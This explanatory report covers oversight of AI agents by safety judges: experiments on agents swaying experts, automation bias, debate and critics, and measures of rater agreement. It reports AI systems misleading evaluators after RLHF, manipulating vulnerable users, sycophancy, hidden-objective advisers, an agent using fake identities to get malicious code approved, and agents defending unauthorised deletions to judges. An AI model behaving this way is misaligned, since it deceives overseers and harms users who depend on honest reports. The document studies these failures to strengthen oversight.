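### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (late October 2026) announced a randomised experiment on whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the details. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it.

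The analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time, because a coin had picked its side. If $q$ is the share of choices that follow the agent, its preference changes the chance of choosing a given option by

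$$q-(1-q)=2q-1,$$

which is 72 percentage points here. The effect was large for every choice. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, gives rates from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

Many analysts probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the experiment, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. Analysts who already had an opinion reversed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

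Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't reveal its full influence. A safety team therefore can't rule out influence by asking its judges whether the agent swayed them.

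The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. But by then the agent had already influenced how the analysts calculated the programme's benefits. In an additional analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

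These figures probably overstate the influence of an ordinary agent, because the researchers strengthened its preferences. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. That is true of each analyst individually, but a coin flip determined the argument, and most analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite one.

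A judge who asks an agent why it deleted a folder is in a similar position to the analysts, although the analysts weren't judging safety. Suppose the judge normally flags 90 of 100 unsafe sessions, and 20 of those 90 are borderline because it is unclear what the customer had authorised. If the agent defends itself in all 20 and the judge backs down in 60% of them, the judge drops 12 flags and the hit rate falls from 90% to 78%.

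### When training rewards looking right

The analysts' agent argued for a side because researchers had told it to, but a model can also learn to mislead its judges without being told to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This rewards any answer the raters approve of, including answers with mistakes they can't detect.

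Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested models on reading questions and programming problems before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, and the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators ran.

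If an agent's training affected a safety judge as much as it affected the evaluators who checked programs, the judge would find 72 of the 100 unsafe sessions instead of 90. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a judge who has half an hour per transcript. The models were also small by current standards, and a model that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to make its answers look right. Better models can more often get approval by being correct, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

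*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A judge who read a small random sample of sessions might miss the manipulation.

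In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. According to its *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and it released the update. So people can detect this kind of problem, but that doesn't help if the developer gives their verdicts too little weight.

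One possible remedy is to collect ratings later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the model's advice before asking for a rating. Training on these ratings produced models that helped people reach their goals more often. Before rating an agent session, an evaluator could, for example, wait until the customer had checked the restored files, though some harms take months to appear.

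A developer should also reserve a separate group of judges for release decisions and keep their verdicts out of training. If every flag becomes a training signal, the next model learns partly to behave better and partly to avoid flags, and the same judges can't easily tell the difference. Reserving judges does leave the developer with less training data.

### Advisers with hidden aims

An AI system can steer people towards a worse option and still seem helpful to most of them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred one by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still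 called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

Telling people about an adviser's interest may not protect them either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also influenced people, but significantly less.

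A trained judge with a transcript should be harder to mislead than these participants, who were choosing products or dealing with personal problems. People sometimes resist direct pressure, too. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes a 2026 incident in which an agent tested by the UK's AI Security Institute used fake online identities to try to get a person to approve malicious code, and failed. But judges' satisfaction is a poor way to evaluate an assistant, since most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were satisfied with advisers that made their choices worse.

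### Automation bias in mammography

An assistant can mislead a judge even without a hidden aim. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

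| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with a correct suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave far fewer correct grades when the suggestion was wrong. There were only five of them, so the figure for that group is imprecise. Among the 50 analysts, by contrast, neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. One possible reason for the difference is that an X-ray contains evidence that can contradict a bad suggestion, and experts are better at seeing it, while the analysts' choices had no right answer. If that is the reason, experience should help safety judges resist bad advice about whether a deletion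 happened more than bad advice about whether it was reasonable.

In real screening, AI suggestions are wrong much less often than in this experiment, and the results are much better. The MASAI trial randomly assigned over 100,000 women in Sweden to standard screening or to screening in which AI sorted the X-rays by risk and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI-supported group. The false-alarm rate was not significantly higher. These results came from the whole arrangement, including how the AI divided cases between readers, so they don't show that every reader became more accurate when shown AI suggestions.

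### How good an assistant has to be

Suppose an assistant labels each session safe or unsafe before the judge reads it. Let $a$ be the share of unsafe sessions that it labels correctly, $h_1$ the judge's hit rate when the label is correct, and $h_0$ the hit rate when it is wrong. The judge's overall hit rate is then

$$H=ah_1+(1-a)h_0.$$

The judge in the running example has a hit rate of 90% without help. Suppose that correct labels raise it to 97%, while wrong labels lower it to 30%:

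| Unsafe sessions the assistant labels correctly | Judge alone | Assistant alone | Judge with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 90 | 80 | 84 |
| 90 of 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 98 of 100 | 90 | 98 | 96 |

With these assumptions, the assistant has to label about 90% of unsafe sessions correctly to avoid making the judge worse. A weaker assistant could still be useful if it reduced false alarms or reading time. A very good assistant improves the judge's performance, but the two together still find fewer unsafe sessions than the assistant alone, because the judge sometimes overrules a correct warning.

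In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but modestly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. The combination also tended to lose accuracy in tasks where people chose between given options, as safety judges do.

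This may be because people who are good at a task are better at recognising when the AI is wrong. But the experiments differed widely in their tasks and designs, and the most recent dated from 2023. AI systems have improved much since then, so a person probably now makes the result worse in more reviews. In Anthropic's permission experiment, for example, the 1,053 testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier's detection rate.

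A developer therefore needs to measure the judge alone, the assistant alone and both together. The last row of the table would look like a complete success if the pair were compared only with the unaided judge, and like a failure if the pair were compared only with the assistant. The results don't settle whether to keep the judge, who may also be there to take responsibility or to decide what a customer would accept.

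### Critiques and debates

An assistant can also point out possible problems and leave the verdict to the judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

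Safety judges do useful work when they reject problems that a critic has invented, but there may be many to reject. If a critic invents a plausible problem in 5% of safe sessions, judges have 495 false leads to check each week, as many as the false alarms they already raise without help. Each lead also tests whether the judge will check the transcript or just accept the criticism.

Debate is an attempt to make such checking easier. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, in the hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate or the story.

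That comparison favours debate because the debaters also gave judges information they couldn't get any other way. A stricter test compares debate with a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% with one adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), AI systems argued about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people often have strong opinions. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% over a single AI adviser and made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

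But arguments don't always help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave readers one written argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't improve accuracy, whereas relevant excerpts from the text did. The format didn't allow rebuttal, which is supposed to be debate's main advantage.

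*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also found that evidence helped more than explanations when people checked facts in AI-written text. People relied too much on an assistant that gave its verdict, confidence and explanation, but relied more appropriately on one that showed only search results and other evidence. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

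At worst, an assistant makes people both more confident and less accurate. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could say that they didn't know. The AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" much less often, and their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

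These studies suggest that an assistant improves judges' accuracy when it is usually right or directs them to evidence they can check and understand. If it supplies only a conclusion or a fluent explanation, judges may accept more of its suggestions and feel more certain without becoming more accurate. None of these experiments used agent transcripts. Debate might work less well on transcripts, because a debater can quote the command that deleted a folder but may have nothing to quote about why the agent ran it.

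### Recording a verdict first

Fingerprint examiners have long faced a similar problem. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the train bombings in Madrid. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had reinterpreted parts of the unclear fingerprint from Madrid to fit the features of Mayfield's print. A procedure called linear sequential unmasking makes such reinterpretation harder by having the examiner record what is visible in the unidentified print before seeing the suspect's.

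A safety judge could likewise read the transcript and record a verdict before seeing the assistant's opinion. The judge could also see a list of the agent's actions before reading the agent's own explanation. The developer should keep the first verdict even if the judge changes it. Forming an opinion first gives limited protection against the AI's influence, as the analysts who reversed theirs showed, but with the first verdict saved, the developer can at least see when the AI changed a judge's mind and in which direction.

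*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first didn't make the task take longer. So this procedure can make judges more independent without making them more accurate, and some will defend their first answer because it is theirs.

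People may dislike having to decide before they see the AI's advice, though. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that make people think before they accept AI advice, including one in which they decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer that chooses review software by asking judges what they like could easily pick a design that does less to reduce overreliance.

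If the judge must read the transcript before seeing the assistant's highlights, the highlights can't shorten that reading. A developer could require this unaided reading for a random tenth of sessions, let judges use the assistant from the start on the rest, and compare the two sets of verdicts.

### Evidence the agent didn't write

An agent can describe a deletion as a clean-up, but it can't easily change copies of the storage that other software made before and after the session. Developers can also use software outside the agent's control to record network traffic, payments and permission changes. A judge can check the agent's account against these records. Such checks are probably the most useful safeguard against a misleading account, because they don't depend on the judge being suspicious.

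Outside records cost money to build and store, take time to read, and cover only what someone decided to record. They can show that an agent sent a file to an unknown address, but not whether it meant to leak the file or had copied the wrong address. An agent with enough access might also alter the records, so they should be kept on a system it can't write to.

An assistant needs independent evidence as well. If it reads only the agent's summary, it can't find what the summary omits, and its agreement with the agent may make the judge more confident for no good reason. Using a different model as the assistant helps a little. Tony Garcia, who oversees technology and security at the financial infrastructure company Infineo, told TechTarget that he has one agent write code and another, based on a different model, look for weaknesses in it. But different models can still make the same mistakes.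 Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

Having every judge use the same model is a bigger problem. KIberblick reported that in Anthropic's experiment, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when researchers ran it without hidden preferences. If 125 judges all ask the same assistant about a borderline deletion, they may agree because they were all given the same argument. Their agreement would then be very weak evidence of whether the session was safe.

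### Hiding the model's name

Judges may be more forgiving if they know a session came from their employer's best model, and harsher if it came from a competitor's. Peer review has a similar problem. In an experiment at a computer science conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers from famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who couldn't.

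Removing a model's name from a transcript is easy, but judges may still recognise its style. A developer can check by asking them to guess which model they reviewed. If there are four models and judges guess correctly 70% of the time, removing the names hasn't hidden the models' identities. Judges also lose useful information, such as knowing that a particular model often invents test results. To make up for this, the developer could give them a list of known problems from all its models.

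Hiding that advice came from an AI system probably helps less. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube et al. gave doctors chest X-ray advice written by human experts but sometimes labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label, so removing the AI label wouldn't have protected them.

### Requiring a reason tied to the record

A judge who has to explain a verdict may think more carefully, but the explanation doesn't prove that the judge thought independently. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment could justify their choices, often with the agent's own arguments. A stricter rule requires the judge to cite the log line that supports the verdict. That line must record an event, such as a command or a customer's instruction, rather than the agent's description of one.

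This works well for flags, but no single line proves that a session was safe. For a safe session, the judge could instead identify the riskiest action and the instruction that authorised it. The rule should apply to both verdicts, so that clearing a session isn't the easier option. At two minutes a session, the rule would add 333 hours of work a week, or the work of about eight people. Judges may also cite whichever line the assistant highlighted, so the software should record whether they found their line before or after seeing the highlights.

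| Safeguard | Best use | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict before advice | Reducing and measuring an assistant's influence | Highlights can't save reading time | Judges may also reject good advice |
| Evidence from outside the agent | Checking the agent's account | Building, storing and reading the records | Rarely shows intent |
| Hidden model name | Reducing favouritism between models | Judges can't use what they know about a model | Judges may recognise its style |
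| Reason tied to the record | Making borrowed arguments easier to check | About eight more people in the running example | Judges may cite lines the AI selected |

If the developer can use only one of these measures, outside evidence is probably the best choice for judging agents with tools, because without it even an independent judge may be relying on a false account of what the agent did. Having judges record their verdict before seeing an AI assistant's suggestion matters more when an assistant suggests verdicts and the judge already has a reliable record of the agent's actions.

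To test whether a safeguard works, a developer can randomise the advice judges see, as Anthropic's experiment did. On practice sessions with known answers, it shows judges either advice that the session is safe or advice that it is unsafe. The difference between the two flag rates measures how much the advice affects them. If judges flag 95% of the unsafe sessions after one kind of advice and 35% after the other, the advice changes the flag rate by 60 percentage points. The developer can then repeat the test with judges who record a verdict before seeing the advice. It should look at safe and unsafe sessions separately, because judges who ignored all advice would score zero even if the assistant could have corrected many of their mistakes.

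## Writing the question and measuring agreement between judges

Two judges can read the same transcript with no AI to influence them and still give opposite verdicts, because they are answering different questions. One flags a session if the agent did anything without permission, while the other flags it only if somebody could have been harmed. Better transcripts or shorter shifts won't make these judges agree. The developer has to decide which question it is asking, write it down, and check that different judges understand it the same way.

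### Defining "unsafe"

Changing the scoring rule can change the results a lot even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 700 risky moments in phone use, such as a payment screen that appears when the user has only asked to download a song. They scored each agent's next action against a protocol, which sets out what the agent may do without asking the user again. When they rescored 200 stored outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro under a different protocol, the unsafe share rose from 7.5% to 34%.

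The same study shows why "Did anything bad happen?" is a poor question. The phone agent AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, but that figure combines the 19% of the time when it chose the safe action with the 71.5% when it did nothing useful, for example because it tapped the wrong part of the screen. A judge who looked only for harm would give this agent a good score, yet a later version that tapped accurately might be much more dangerous. Tang and colleagues therefore used three verdicts: safe, unsafe, and failure to do anything useful.

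A definition also has to cover attempts that fail and harmful steps that the agent later reverses, or each judge will make up their own rule for them. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how safely agents plan long computer tasks, told judges to call a session safe only if every step met a safety criterion written for that case. A session still counted as unsafe if the agent committed to something unsafe and then crashed.

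In the running example, the developer might start with this definition: "A session is unsafe if the agent took, or tried to take, an action that the customer had not authorised and that could have caused somebody to lose money, data or privacy." Under this definition, a session in which the agent helped a customer send threats would count as safe, because the customer authorised the threats. So the definition needs a second clause about requests the agent should refuse.

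### Severity, likelihood and intent

People often combine several judgments when they call something unsafe. Suppose an agent copies a customer database to a public web address and removes it a minute later. The possible harm was severe, it was unlikely that anyone would find the file in that time, and the agent may have confused two addresses. Two judges could agree on all of this and still give opposite verdicts, because one cares most about severity and the other about intent.

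Asking judges about severity, authorisation and likelihood separately shows where they disagree. Tang and colleagues graded the severity of each case as reversible but costly, socially irreversible, financially irreversible or destructive. They recorded separately whether the user had authorised the action explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Judges should estimate the likelihood of harm as of when the agent acted, because otherwise a lucky outcome can make a reckless action look harmless.

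Some of these questions are harder to answer consistently than others. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with experience in agent safety labelled 50 unsafe sessions. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on both where the risk came from and what harm it could do. They matched only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed.

Intent is probably harder still, because a log rarely shows it. It's usually better to keep it out of the main verdict, since a customer whose backups are gone needs help whether or not the agent meant to delete them. Judges can record evidence of intent in a separate field, because the developer will need that evidence to decide how to fix the model.

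### Choosing a scale and allowing "cannot tell"

A yes-or-no verdict suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to send a session to the incident team. A severity rating needs more levels, and each level needs a description, such as "the customer could undo the damage within a day", because without one, two judges may give the same damage different scores.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) had people score agents from 0 to 3 on helpfulness and on the risk of their tool calls. People gave the same score 49.6% of the time for helpfulness and 91.5% of the time for risk. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raises agreement to 68.2% for helpfulness, but only to 91.7% for risk. So when people disagreed about risk, their scores were nearly always at least two points apart. They probably noticed different things in the record or understood the question differently, since a slightly stricter judge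 would usually be only one point away.

Judges also need a "cannot tell" option. Without it, a judge who doesn't know what the customer authorised has to guess, and nobody can later distinguish the guess from a real verdict. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, compared a car's planned path with an expert driver's. It taught annotators to abstain when they couldn't reliably explain why the expert had driven that way.

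Judges may use "cannot tell" to avoid difficult sessions. Requiring them to name the missing information should help. The developer also has to decide in advance how to treat sessions marked "cannot tell". If judges can't tell in 300 of the 10,000 weekly sessions, sending them all to the incident team would increase the 585 flags it already gets by about half. Treating them as safe adds no work at first, but could clear some of the sessions where the agent hid what it did.

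### Running a pilot

The developer can then test the question on a small set of sessions:

1. Write the definition and the form, with examples of sessions that fall just on either side of the line.
2. Choose about 200 sessions, many of them suspicious, because unsafe ones are rare in normal traffic.
3. Have at least two judges rate every session without seeing each other's answers. They should be people who will do the job, because whoever wrote the rule already knows what it was supposed to mean.
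4. Calculate agreement separately for each question on the form.
5. Go through the disagreements with the judges, and ask which line of the record or which words of the rule led to each verdict.
6. Revise the rule and repeat the test on new sessions.

The sessions have to be new, because judges would agree more on sessions they had already discussed even if the revised rule were no clearer. If each transcript takes half an hour, one round with two judges takes 200 hours. It therefore makes sense to try the first draft on 20 or 30 sessions before paying for a full round.

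Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement* that written guidelines typically need several rounds. Once judges agree well enough, each session needs only one judge, which saves most of the cost. The developer should still give a small share of live sessions to two judges, because judges can start to interpret the rule differently again.

### Five measures of agreement

Suppose two judges rate $N$ sessions. They both flag $a$ of them and both clear $d$. The first judge alone flags $b$, and the second alone flags $c$.

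*Percentage agreement* is the share of sessions on which they give the same verdict:

$$P_o=\frac{a+d}{N}$$

It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Two people who clear everything without reading it agree 100% of the time.

Several measures correct for luck with the same formula,

$$\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. But as Menzner and Leidner point out, nobody can observe $P_e$. It depends on an assumption about how judges would answer by chance, and each measure makes a different one.

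*Cohen's kappa* calculates the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, as if each judge flagged sessions at random but at their own usual rate. If the rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $P_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled at random, $D_e$, so that $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$. It works with any number of judges and with missing verdicts. It can also count a disagreement between verdicts of 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3.

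*Gwet's AC1* calculates chance agreement as $P_e=2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of sessions that the judges flag. $P_e$ is small when nearly all verdicts are the same, so AC1 stays high in cases where kappa falls sharply.

*Agreement on unsafe cases* ignores the sessions that both judges cleared:

$$\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

This is roughly the chance that a session flagged by one judge is also flagged by the other. It doesn't correct for luck.

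| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Always, alongside another measure | High when nearly every case is safe |
| Cohen's kappa | Two judges who rate the same cases | Very low or undefined when one verdict dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | More than two judges, missing verdicts or a severity scale | Also falls when one verdict dominates |
| Gwet's AC1 | A second opinion on kappa when agreement that cases are safe matters | Can be high for judges who flag at random |
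| Agreement on unsafe cases | Finding rare unsafe cases | Imprecise when judges flag few cases |

### Two sets of 200 sessions

The differences matter most when unsafe sessions are rare. In both sets below, two judges agree on 160 of 200 sessions.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 80 | 5 |
| Both clear | 80 | 155 |
| Only the first judge flags | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second judge flags | 20 | 20 |
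| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Agreement on unsafe cases | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the balanced set, each judge flags half the sessions, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore $(0.8-0.5)/0.5=0.60$.

In the lopsided set, each judge flags 25 of the 200 sessions, or 12.5%. Chance agreement is $0.125^2+0.875^2=0.781$, so kappa is $(0.8-0.781)/(1-0.781)=0.09$. The judges flagged five of the same sessions, hardly more than the three or so we would expect if each had picked 25 at random.

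AC1 gives the opposite impression. Its chance agreement is $2\times0.125\times0.875=0.219$, so the result is 0.74. This reflects the judges' real agreement that 155 sessions are safe. But two judges who each flagged one session in eight at random would score about 0.72, so 0.74 is almost no evidence that these judges recognise the same problems.

Agreement on unsafe cases is the easiest figure to act on. When one judge flags a session in the lopsided set, the other also flags it only one time in five. If the developer assigned one judge to each session, the incident team's work would depend mostly on which judge read which session.

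Sometimes kappa is low only because the sample is too uniform. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0. This happens when one rater gives every item the same score, because the agreement expected by chance then equals the observed agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI, also reports a kappa of 0 where one annotator always gave the same answer. These raters may be excellent, but samples this uniform can't show whether they can tell the categories apart. The fix is to add more unsafe sessions to the pilot, since switching to AC1 only raises the score.

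Statisticians still disagree about AC1. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample, but also a reply by Vach and Gerke arguing that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than correcting it. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure before seeing the results. A developer who chose afterwards could report either 0.09 or 0.74 for the lopsided set.

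### Confidence intervals and verbal labels

With 200 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.49 to 0.71 in the balanced set and about -0.08 to 0.25 in the lopsided set. Agreement on unsafe cases in the lopsided set could be from about 0.1 to 0.4, because it is calculated from only the 45 sessions that at least one judge flagged.

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate such intervals. A program repeatedly draws a new sample from the original cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure each time. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) did this 10,000 times. If several sessions involve the same incident, the program should draw whole incidents rather than individual sessions, or the interval will be too narrow.

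Many papers also translate kappa into words. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *AdversaBench* (2026) calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate", so a kappa of 0.7 can sound good or mediocre depending on the paper.

These labels also don't account for the base rate. Suppose two judges both have the running example's hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5%, and make their mistakes independently. If half the test sessions are unsafe, their kappa is 0.72. On an ordinary week's traffic, where 1% are unsafe, it is 0.13. The judges are equally good in both cases, but the label for their agreement would drop from "substantial" to "slight", the scale's second-lowest grade. A developer should therefore compare kappas only between sets with similar shares of unsafe sessions.

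### Agreement in studies of AI agents

Tang and colleagues had two internet industry professionals label outputs from eight phone agents. Neither could see the agents' names, the automated scores or the other's answers. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs, with a kappa of 0.78, and on 85% of 40 borderline outputs, with a kappa of 0.75.

Reporting borderline cases separately is good practice, because a test full of easy cases can hide poor agreement on hard ones. The two figures here are almost the same, but the interval for the borderline kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so forty cases are too few to show that people agree as well on the hard ones.

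In LPS-Bench, two annotators independently labelled 216 sessions from three models as safe, unsafe or failed, and agreed on 210 of them (97.2%). Chen and colleagues don't report a kappa, but the benchmark's results suggest that roughly a third of these sessions were safe, so chance can't explain much of the agreement. The criteria written for each case probably helped, since the annotators only had to decide whether the agent had met a specific requirement. Both annotators were on the research team and had experience in agent safety, so outsiders might agree less.

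The study then tested an automated judge, DeepSeek-R1, against the annotators' verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other on 210 sessions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict on 202 of them (96.2%). The researchers left out the six sessions on which the annotators disagreed, because there was no single human answer to compare with.

This exclusion makes the automated judge look better than it is, because when two people give different labels, it can match at most one of them. Over all 216 sessions, it matched between 93.5% and 94.9% of the individual human labels. It therefore agreed with a typical annotator somewhat less often than the annotators agreed with each other, although the published figures of 96.2% and 97.2% make the two rates look nearly equal.

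The effect is larger when people disagree more often. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), another test of agents, pairs of students agreed on 128 of 160 sessions, or 80%. The automated judge matched 85.2% of the verdicts they agreed on, but only 78.1% of all individual verdicts. That is still a good result, since the students matched each other only 80% of the time. But someone who saw only the 85.2% might conclude that the automated judge was more reliable than a person.

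The sessions that researchers exclude also tend to be the ones a developer most needs help with. If a release decision depends on whether an agent's deletions were acceptable, the automated judge's accuracy on undisputed cases is weak evidence about whether to trust it.

A single agreement figure may also not show where judges disagree. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people checked 76 responses that an automated judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. Each person rejected between zero and three of the "safe" labels. They rejected five, seven and 15 of the "unsafe" labels, so the most lenient person judged three times as many of these responses safe as the strictest did.

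### Why judges disagree

A developer can't tell from a low agreement score what to fix, because judges disagree for several reasons. Careless judges need rest, supervision or replacement. If the rule is unclear, the developer needs to rewrite it, and if the judges lack information, the developer needs to give them a better record. None of these fixes will help if judges understand the rule and the facts but have different values.

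Reviewing the disagreements usually reveals their cause. A careless judge will often change the verdict after seeing the relevant line again. If the rule is ambiguous, both judges can point to words in it that support their verdicts. If information is missing, they should agree once someone supplies it. Of the eight cases that *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped from a test of agents, four lacked a clear request from the user and four had more than one defensible label.

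Judges who agree on the facts can still disagree because their values differ. Suppose an employer tells an agent to find out who leaked a document, and the agent reads employees' private messages. Two judges may agree that the employer authorised this and still disagree about whether it was acceptable. A similar problem arose in the driving study, because cautious and aggressive drivers have different ideas of a safe distance.

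*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the study, 123 people in the United States rated 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For each conversation, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for a person if that person answered "yes" to any question.

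They removed 19 people for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed often. About 33% of their ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

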